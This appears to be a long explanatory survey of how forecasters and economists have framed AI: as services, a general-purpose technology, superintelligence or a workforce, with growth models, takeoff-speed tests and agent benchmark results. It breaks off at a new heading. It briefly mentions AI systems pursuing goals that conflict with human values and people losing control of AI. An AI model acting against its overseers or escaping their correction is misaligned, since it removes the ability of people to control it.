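*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. One doubtful conclusion is that a general, self-directed agent would offer no substantial extra value. A publisher who wants a translation needs only a service, but an investor who wants to make money by any legal means may prefer a system that finds its own opportunities with hardly any supervision. Drexler answered that leaders have little incentive to give up strategic decisions, where the stakes are high and speed matters less. This answer is more persuasive for a government considering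 war than for the investor.

### Dafoe names the outlooks

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published Drexler's report, also housed an AI governance centre under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In his research agenda, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) called AI "a potent general purpose technology" in the first sentence and then described four possible sources of catastrophe. Rulers could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make tyranny last. AI could give great powers an incentive to go to war, or escalate a crisis faster than people could manage. Superhuman systems could act against human values. Competition could force everyone to go on sacrificing what they valued to keep up. Only the danger from superhuman systems requires AI to have aims that conflict with people's.

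Dafoe also worked on that danger. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what governments should want from policy if machines became superintelligent.

Two years later, Dafoe (2020) named the outlooks in *AI Governance*, an essay on the field's aims. The *superintelligence perspective* focuses on an AI agent far more capable than people, and is most useful if takeoff is fast. The *general-purpose technology perspective* compares AI with steam power, electricity and computers, and Dafoe thought it closest to the opinion of most economists and policy analysts. He placed the *AI ecology perspective* between these two. In it, many different systems coexist, some like agents and others like services or companies, and Drexler's model was one of his examples.

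Dafoe thought AI could be dangerous even if it resembled electricity. He used the combustion engine to explain what he called *structural risk*. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to blame any of these on one careless or malicious person. Similarly, AI might improve the sensors that find nuclear missiles and so make a first strike more tempting, even if every system worked as its designers intended. In the interview *How will we govern super-powerful AI?*, Dafoe said that whether AI would want to dominate the world was "not the issue". He thought AI would probably bring power and wealth, and that this was reason enough to govern it.

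He considered the perspectives compatible and recommended a "broad and diverse portfolio" of work. In his view, researchers most worried about superintelligence should concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build it. The more weight they gave to the other perspectives, the more they would need experts on war, trade, inequality and government.

### What can anyone do about a general-purpose technology?

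Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Dafoe's, used electricity and industrialisation to ask how much anyone can change the long-run effects of such a technology. Even people who foresee an enormously important invention may be unable to improve its distant effects. A reformer in 1880 who knew that electricity would transform every industry could have saved lives within a few years by campaigning for safe wiring. It is much harder to name something she could have done that would make life better today, because other people would probably have developed the technology and corrected most of its early faults anyway.

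To have a lasting effect, she would have needed a choice that had several possible outcomes and that later generations could not easily reverse. On the superintelligence view, AI presents such a choice, because nobody could correct a mistake that ended human control. Anyone who holds the ordinary view has to identify one, and Dafoe's candidates included a permanent tyranny and a nuclear war.

Dafoe (2022) cited Garfinkel in calling AI a general-purpose technology, and expected its effects to be "broad, deep, and hard to foresee". This makes detailed plans less useful. Dafoe's 2020 essay gave the example of H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the need for international control. The attempt to establish that control in 1945 and 1946 depended on personalities, espionage and bargaining that Wells could not have known about. Dafoe concluded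 that a plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but would leave the people who had worked on it better prepared. He put roughly 80% of the value of research on AI governance in things like expertise and trusted advisers, and the rest in the written results.

### Transformative AI as a measure of size

In 2016 Karnofsky, by then directing grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe's 2018 agenda adopted the definition. The definition uses history to set how much must change, but doesn't specify what the AI is like. Either a single superintelligent agent or thousands of Drexler's services could meet it.

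Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later divided the idea of transformative AI into three levels, partly because AI could have very large effects without matching human abilities. *Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. *Transformative* AI would change most important parts of society, roughly as electricity did. *Radically transformative* AI would change the course of human progress, as farming and industrialisation did.

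Karnofsky's threshold therefore corresponds to their highest level, so someone who calls AI "transformative" may mean that it is comparable to electricity or to the Industrial Revolution. Neither scheme specifies how quickly the change would come or whether people would stay in charge of it. This made the vocabulary useful to people who disagreed about agency, but they could agree that AI would be transformative and still want opposite policies.

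### The open letters of 2023

The policies became a subject of public argument in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed this statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

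Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the March letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected present ones, such as people's reliance on inaccurate tools. They preferred to regulate AI products through safety and consumer protection law. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed much of the proposed regulation, wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Ng had already compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

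Dafoe's portfolio could include both outlooks, but people deciding whether to pause AI training have to choose between them. A pause makes sense if the danger comes from the system itself, because people then have to act before anyone builds the next one. If the danger comes from how people use AI, a pause leaves existing products on sale and delays useful new ones.

| Question | Ordinary-technology view | Drexler's services | Superintelligence view |
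|---|---|---|---|
| Where does harm originate? | In misuse, accidents and competition between people | In the same places, and in dangerous agents that somebody chooses to build | Mainly in the system, if its goals conflict with human interests |
| What sets the pace? | How fast people, firms and laws adapt | How fast AI automates AI research | How fast AI improves, especially once it can improve itself |
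| Is AI an actor? | No, people direct it and answer for it | Only if somebody builds it as one | Yes, once it is capable enough |

An answer in one row does not determine the answers in the others. Karnofsky denied in 2012 that AGI had to be an agent, but he expected it to be immensely powerful. Drexler's view combined human direction of AI with very fast progress.

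## The view that change will be gradual but growth explosive, 2018 to 2026

Drexler expected very fast progress without a single superintelligent agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, also expected very fast progress, but without a sudden jump. In a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds" he predicted that takeoff would be "slow", meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The research project AI Impacts later compared this test with economic history.

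### How slow is a slow takeoff?

The test sounds cautious until one works out the growth rates.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3%, roughly the recent rate |
| About 7 years | 10%, the rate of China's fastest decades |
| 4 years | 19%, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense |
| Under 3 years | 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth |
| 1 year | 100% |

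In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale.

Christiano reasoned that a weaker version of any machine is easier to build, and that a slightly weaker AGI would be nearly as useful. Somebody would build and sell the weaker version first, so the economy would already be growing extraordinarily fast when the stronger one arrived. A slow takeoff in this sense brings large changes sooner than a fast one, in which the world could look much as it does now until shortly before one system overtakes everyone.

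The best opposing argument Christiano could find was the gap between chimpanzees and people, whose brains differ far less than their achievements. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies will select every AI system for usefulness. He later debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

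By this test, if world output first doubled within a single year in 2032, a slow takeoff would require an earlier doubling that began no later than 2028. Anyone who expects such growth within a few years, while the economy is still growing normally, should therefore expect a fast takeoff, even if each new model is only a little better than the last. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI may improve steadily but barely affect output until it can do nearly everything, because the work it cannot do holds back the rest.

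Output is therefore an imperfect measure of AI progress, and if people lost control of AI before output had ever doubled in a year, the test would have no result. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson instead measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

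### Why replacing workers changes the mathematics of growth

Economists often describe output, Y, with a formula such as:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but keeps the same number of workers, its output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. The next doubling adds another 23%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles each time. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

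Now suppose that AI can do any job. Investment can then add labour as well as machines, and doubling both doubles output. The formula simplifies to Y = A × K, where K includes the AI workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the resulting growth rate:

growth of output = *g* + *s* × A − *d*

The rate of technical progress is *g*, *s* is the share of output invested, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. With *g* at 1%, *s* at 25%, *d* at 5% and *A* at 0.4, output grows by 6% a year. If better technology raises *A* to 0.8, growth is 16%, and at 1.6 it is 36%. Better technology permanently raises the growth rate here, whereas in the ordinary formula it raises the level of output.

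Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be. Both researchers worked at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies and forecasts AI progress. Even with no technical progress, they found, output would grow by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

They took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and put the price of enough hardware to match it at about $15,000. At that price, an economy needs to invest 20% of its output, a share that Western countries have reached and several East Asian countries have far exceeded. At $30,000 the requirement rises to 32%, and at $75,000 to 62%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI software can become as efficient as the brain, and the estimate of the brain's computing power is only a best guess.

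Two factories need twice the machinery of one, but both can use the same invention. Doubling every input, including research effort, should therefore more than double output. New ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate for the American economy in which doubling research effort still eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling every input would then multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5.

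Under those assumptions, growth keeps accelerating. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by about a quarter, so the next doubling takes about 80% as long. If the first doubling took ten years, the second would take eight and the third about six and a half, and infinitely many doublings would take roughly 50 years in total. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite on a finite date. In a Type I explosion, growth rates also rise without limit, but output is finite at every date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the Type II result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

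Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if a 1% increase in machines and AI workers raised output by as little as 0.68%, so some shortage of land or minerals would not prevent the acceleration.

For much of history, more output may have fed more people, who had more ideas. The link between output and population broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In a 2021 report, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, Davidson argued that AI could restore the link, because society could again turn output into workers. He tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu thought there was about an even chance that both widespread automation and explosive growth would happen by 2100.

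They also considered nine objections. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only with lasting worldwide coordination, because the incentives to use AI would be strong and the cost of training it was falling. They complained that people who point to limits on land or energy rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the limits would allow explosive growth. They conceded that their forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

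### What one missing step does to the total

Suppose a workshop has ten workers, each doing one of ten equally long steps in making a chair. Machines then take over nine of the steps and do them instantly. If the nine displaced workers can all help with the last step, the workshop makes ten times as many chairs, and improving the machines further can't raise that figure. If only the tenth worker knows how to do the last step, production doesn't rise at all. Computer engineers call this kind of tenfold limit Amdahl's law, and economists call a step like the last one a weak link.

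Most work is less rigid than this, because people can often make do with less of one thing and more of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily they can do so. When σ is 0, nothing can substitute for anything else, and once σ reaches 1, no task is essential.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, asked what would happen if AI did some part of the economy's work with infinite productivity. If that work accounts for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

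(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The last row of the table applies their formula to an economy in which AI does nine tenths of the work.

| Work done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | ×1.007 | ×1.02 | ×1.06 |
| All cognitive work, one third | ×1.14 | ×1.5 | ×3.38 |
| Nine tenths of all work | ×2.15 | ×10 | ×1,000 |

An unautomated tenth of the work can therefore limit the gain to tenfold, to about twofold, or hardly at all. The size of the limit depends on σ, which economists have to estimate from past data. The formula also leaves out displaced workers. If office staff moved into nursing or construction, output there would rise and the gain from automating cognitive work would be larger than the table shows.

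Weak links differ from the implementation lags that Brynjolfsson and colleagues described. A lag ends once firms have reorganised, but a weak link limits output until someone can automate it, even in a perfectly organised economy.

Aghion and colleagues used weak links to explain why growth had not kept accelerating through two centuries of automation. In their model, growth can stay steady even as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, as they have on food, and a growing share on whatever is still hard to produce, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

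The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Aghion and colleagues modelled an AI that improves its own thinking without limit and found that it might have only a modest direct effect on output, because production also needs physical work. Output would explode if the AI could also invent far more productive ways of doing that work. They also found conditions under which growth explodes before automation is complete, but these require σ to be at least 1.

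### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. They also estimated that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. The gains came mostly from moving work from people, who improve slowly at a task, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

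No official statistics record how many tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halved the estimated pace of automation, the machines' minimum advantage in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the finding depends a good deal on ChatGPT's estimates.

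They then simulated two futures, both with σ = 0.3. In one, machines everywhere continue to improve at their historical pace, and in the other they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have.

| | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
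| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual outcome | 19% a year, after a very long transition | Infinite income before 2060 |

The feedback number measures how strongly growth reinforces itself. More output pays for more research, which leads to more automation and then to more output. Below 1 the process settles down, and above 1 it explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

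feedback = (people's own improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of output

At the historical pace, this ratio is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. An automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would raise it to the threshold of 1. Given how they measured automation, nobody can be confident which side of that threshold the economy is on. This hardly matters for the next few decades, because the effects build up so slowly that incomes in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

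Both outcomes in the bottom row assume that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in either version eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that may need people for several decades include sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

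Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the divide between economists and AI companies to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a talk in which Jones's fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because robots should be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Bottlenecks such as energy would remain, but the elasticity of substitution (σ) would matter much less once human labour was no longer one of them. The blogger also notes that Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

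The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor cites the longer and longer tasks that AI has been completing on a computer, and early demonstrations of robots doing delicate work with their hands. Both sides are making predictions: Bayesian Investor that this progress will extend from software to nursing and wiring, and Jones and Tonetti that such work will be automated at roughly the old pace.

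### Epoch's model and its case for broad automation

Epoch AI built its own model of the transition, *GATE* (2025), which anyone can run online with different assumptions. It works as a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and data centres and pays for research on better hardware and algorithms. Together these produce *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.
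2. The effective compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do. The amount available for running AI determines how many "digital workers" there are.
3. AI, people and capital produce output, and part of the output goes back into step 1.

Users of the model can change how well AI substitutes for people, how quickly returns to research diminish, how much it costs to expand capacity quickly and how much compute full automation requires. They can also assume that all displaced workers find other tasks or that all leave the labour force. The model includes limits on energy and resources such as land. With some settings, it produces growth of around 30% a year.

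GATE calculates the best choices for a planner acting for society's benefit. In the basic version the planner knows in advance how AI will develop, though an optional setting adds uncertainty, which would tend to reduce investment. The results show how much investment would be worthwhile if the model's assumptions were right, which may be far more than companies will risk. The model has a fixed list of tasks and leaves out shortages of training data and technical progress unrelated to AI. Its delays come mainly from building physical capacity, so if the slow-diffusion assumption is right, growth should arrive later than GATE predicts.

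In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed a belief they attributed to the heads of several AI companies, that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research. They calculated that private and public research accounted for about 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points of yearly growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Most of the value of a technology that can do any job should therefore come from ordinary jobs.

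Research also involves more than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that only six needed nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks did. The others involved things like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They concluded that AI able to do the whole job could already do most other jobs, so AI would not "first automate science, then automate everything else".

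They were also doubtful about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so that more and better AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of computers. This feedback loop fails if research needs experiments as well as ideas, because experiments take computing power. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) in American manufacturing at 0.7. If thinking made up half the cost of AI research and became infinitely productive, the weak-link formula with σ = 0.7 would limit the gain to about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, and the strength of the feedback was still disputed in 2026.

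*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* calls the argument "big-if-true" because much discussion assumes that an explosion in AI research will come before an industrial one. One weakness is that past data reflect the contribution of scarce, expensive human researchers, which may be a poor guide to what millions of cheap AI researchers could do. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, one of the two authors agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, but denied that this makes research its most valuable use.

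The argument also undercuts some of Erdil's earlier work. His 2023 case for accelerating growth used an estimate that attributes all productivity growth to research. The later article calls this assumption unsupported and relies instead on better management, learning on the job and other sources of improvement. His calculation about cheap AI workers is unaffected because it does not depend on new ideas.

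Erdil and Barnett expected automation to spread visibly over several years or even decades, displacing many workers well before growth became explosive. They called this a "general automation explosion". It would be as broad as electrification and could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than it does today.

### Losing influence gradually

Weak links delay the benefits of AI but may not delay its dangers. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

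*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society even without an attacker or a hostile machine. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. Employers need workers who can afford to live, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. As AI takes over more of the work, these reasons weaken. People could still vote and shop, but with less and less effect, and losing influence in one area would make it harder to keep in the others. For example, a company that no longer needed staff could use its wealth to influence elections, and the government it helped elect might then do less for people without work.

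Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own societies without any single advance in AI causing it. Each step could be an ordinary business decision, such as replacing a department with software that costs less. They would consider this outcome an existential catastrophe, and they call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and deliberate limits on how fast AI gains influence.

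Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest that the economic part of this danger would be greatest if machines eventually did every task, because growth would explode and the owners of capital would receive all the income. If people always had to do a few essential tasks, income would eventually flow almost entirely to the workers who did them. These weak links, which would keep growth below the explosive forecasts, would therefore also preserve much of people's bargaining power. Even so, if only a small share of tasks still needed people, most people might have little political influence.

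*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If progress stalled, voters and unions would have time to respond. If it accelerated sharply, the danger would look more like the sudden loss of control that the superintelligence view describes. Gradual change also lets people notice a problem and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger case when the people best placed to stop the process also benefit from it, for example when a finance ministry comes to depend on taxes from a few AI companies.

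## AI described as a workforce, 2024 to 2026

Growth models counted AI systems as workers to make the arithmetic possible. From 2024, people who worked at the leading AI companies, or had recently left them, also counted AI systems as workers in public, and meant it more literally. They described AI as staff that a business hires, whereas Kelly and Ng had compared it to electricity that a business buys.

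### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known description of AI as a workforce in June 2024, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding roughly as much again. He wrote that these gains had taken OpenAI's models from preschool level to the level of a smart high-school student between 2019 and 2023, and he expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

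He also thought GPT-4 was more capable than it seemed, and compared it to a bright recruit five minutes into the first day. Three repairs would turn the chatbot into a colleague:

- **Onboarding.** The model would read the company's documents and past conversations, as a new employee does in the first month.
- **Time to think.** Aschenbrenner put human thought at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, which is a few minutes' work.
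- **A computer.** The model would join video calls, send messages and use the same applications as everyone else.

The result would be a *drop-in worker*, an agent that a company could bring in like a new remote employee and leave to work alone on a large project for weeks.

Aschenbrenner accepted much of the argument from implementation lags. Models less capable than the drop-in worker would need "tons of schlep", by which he meant the tedious work of changing procedures and building software around them. The drop-in worker would need far less, because the company would simply give it a job. He thought the tedious work might take longer than the technical repairs. In that case the drop-in worker would arrive before firms had made full use of the weaker models, and the economic value of AI would jump, which he compared to a sonic boom.

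On this account, disappointing productivity figures in 2025 or 2026 are not evidence against the forecast. This makes it hard to test early, as with the argument from lags, but the forecast does include a date. Aschenbrenner said his error bars were large because training data might run out or progress might stop at expert chatbots. He also expected robotics to take longer and regulation to slow the use of AI in medicine and law. These delays mattered little to his larger forecast, since he thought AI able to do the work of AI researchers would be enough to speed up everything else.

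### A country of geniuses

The chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, enlarged the single worker into a nation. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, defined "powerful AI" as a model with roughly these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.
- It can use text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, as a person working remotely does.
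- It can spend hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at about 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams.

He summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The essay focused on the five to ten years after its arrival.

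Amodei did not expect the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to transform the world overnight. More pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes, and he wanted people to ask when more intelligence would similarly stop helping. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would mostly help them build a bigger accelerator sooner. Laws on clinical trials, the conduct of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits impose further limits. He added that some systems are too chaotic to predict and that intelligence cannot break physical laws.

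Amodei thought most of these limits would loosen with time. The geniuses could invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei inferred that many discoveries are delayed more by a lack of insight than by a lack of experiments, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. His examples are discoveries that succeeded, though, and an idea that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many that looked equally promising at the time.

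Amodei's own list of constraints thus includes the slow-diffusion assumption. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agreed with much of his essay but considered human imperfections and existing laws stronger constraints than he did, and so expected slower progress.

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. In January 2026 Amodei treated the country of geniuses as a security problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He then listed what a national security adviser should worry about: the country's own intentions, terrorists who might hire its citizens, a dictator or company that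 might control it, mass unemployment and concentrated wealth even if it traded peacefully, and the side effects of very rapid change. Fortune (2026) led its report with the threat to national security.

### What changes when AI is counted in workers

Unlike a human workforce, which grows through births, schooling and immigration, a workforce of AI systems grows with the supply of chips, and once one system has learned a job, its owner can copy it. Expanding the workforce this way makes explosive economic growth possible in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations. It also shifts attention from how quickly firms reorganise to how quickly data centres can be built.

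Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the most from electric motors, but an office already suits anyone who can read a screen and type. It has manuals, shared folders, job descriptions, and managers who brief people and check on them. If an AI agent can use all of these, it can fit into the office as it is, and there is much less reason to assume that AI will spread slowly.

Describing AI as a number of workers also leads buyers to compare its price with a salary instead of with the price of other software. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of the economy and cognitive work at about a third, so an investor who accepts the framing sees a market more than fifteen times as large.

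Finally, an employee, unlike a motor, has aims, so an employer may reasonably ask whether a new recruit is honest. Amodei's first question about the country of geniuses was what it intended, though he conceded that the analogy is imperfect because an AI system's motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. Describing AI as a workforce may also influence what companies build. A developer who sets out to build a colleague has a reason to give it more independence than the task requires, whereas Drexler's translation service does a translator's work without being anything like an employee.

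In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argued that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it keeps advancing as he expects. When he returned to the company from paternity leave in late February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing Claude's work instead. He compared the effect to adding a great many employees, and he called the AI systems that compiled reports for him "virtual employees".

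His account also shows how much Anthropic changed to accommodate them. Staff built tools to test the large volume of new code and monitor what the agents were doing, and found ways to mark how much of a document Claude had written and how much of it a person endorsed. Some teams revised how many people they expected to hire, and the company looked for both young recruits at ease with language models and very experienced people. These changes took months, not decades, but Anthropic had to reorganise even though it understands its product better than any customer could.

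### Can agents do a freelancer's job?

Describing AI as a workforce implies that an agent can take an assignment written for a person and return work the client would pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test of this claim for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 projects, mostly by paying Upwork freelancers for past work. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis, and each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

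The agent receives the brief and the files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. They were mostly cheap ones, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Almost half of all deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and about a sixth included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

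By July 2026 the top score had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Early reports in Clark's *Import AI 464* and The Decoder gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

Part of the gain came from changes in how the Center ran the agents. It now let each agent work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and it added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. An employer could do the same, so the higher scores fairly measure what was possible in 2026, but they overstate how much the models alone had improved.

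The wage comparison is less favourable to the agent than it first appears, because the employer also pays for failed projects. The Center allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5. At that price and a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with the average professional's $633. Somebody would also have to pick out the acceptable ones. Actual spending was lower, because the $150 was a ceiling, and an employer who knew in advance which projects suited the agent would pay far less.

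Aschenbrenner expected agents to move from short assignments to long ones, but on this test they did no worse on projects that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that capability rose broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps. Economic value could still jump despite smooth progress if AI suddenly became easy to integrate at some level of skill, but neither study shows what that level is.

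Even a perfect score would leave much of a job untested, because the projects exclude anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and someone has already worked out what each brief should ask for. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) wrote for Epoch AI that such tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

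### Software engineers, radiologists and translators

If AI were replacing workers, the occupations it entered first should be shrinking. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, argued that they were not:

- **Software engineers** adopted coding agents unusually quickly, yet he found no sign that the agents were replacing them. He and Kapoor examined companies that had blamed layoffs on AI, and in every case the company was under financial pressure and AI was the more convenient explanation.
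- **Radiologists** had become more numerous in the decade since Geoffrey Hinton predicted their near-extinction within five years, and they were using AI enthusiastically.
- **Translators** had faced software close to human quality for almost ten years. Their employment had stayed roughly stable, and forecasts had it staying so for another decade.

His explanation is that demand grows when work becomes cheaper. Doctors order more scans when scans are quicker, and the amount of text people would like translated is almost unlimited. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to open, and the branches still needed tellers for everything the machines could not do.

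Total employment can hold steady while pay falls or openings for beginners shrink. In Narayanan's own history of software, demand for programmers, whose jobs consisted narrowly of coding, began to fall behind demand for software engineers, who also decide what to build, more than twenty years ago. The cash-machine example also depends on there being work the machine can't do. Extra demand creates jobs for people only while the extra work needs people, and a true drop-in worker could do that work too. Mazeika and colleagues make the same point about calculators, which put human calculators out of work but couldn't do the jobs those people moved to, whereas a generally capable AI might. Employment figures up to 2026 therefore show the effects of AI taking over some of a job's tasks, but not what would happen if it took over all of them.

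Narayanan also rejected the term "drop-in". He said that when factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with electric power, it "did not work". The parallel has a weakness, because power was a tiny part of a factory's costs, while wages are a much larger part of an office's. The electric motors did turn the shafts, but they saved little money. An office employer could gain a good deal by substituting a cheaper AI worker and changing nothing else, even if the largest gains still required a new kind of firm.

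### If coding took no time

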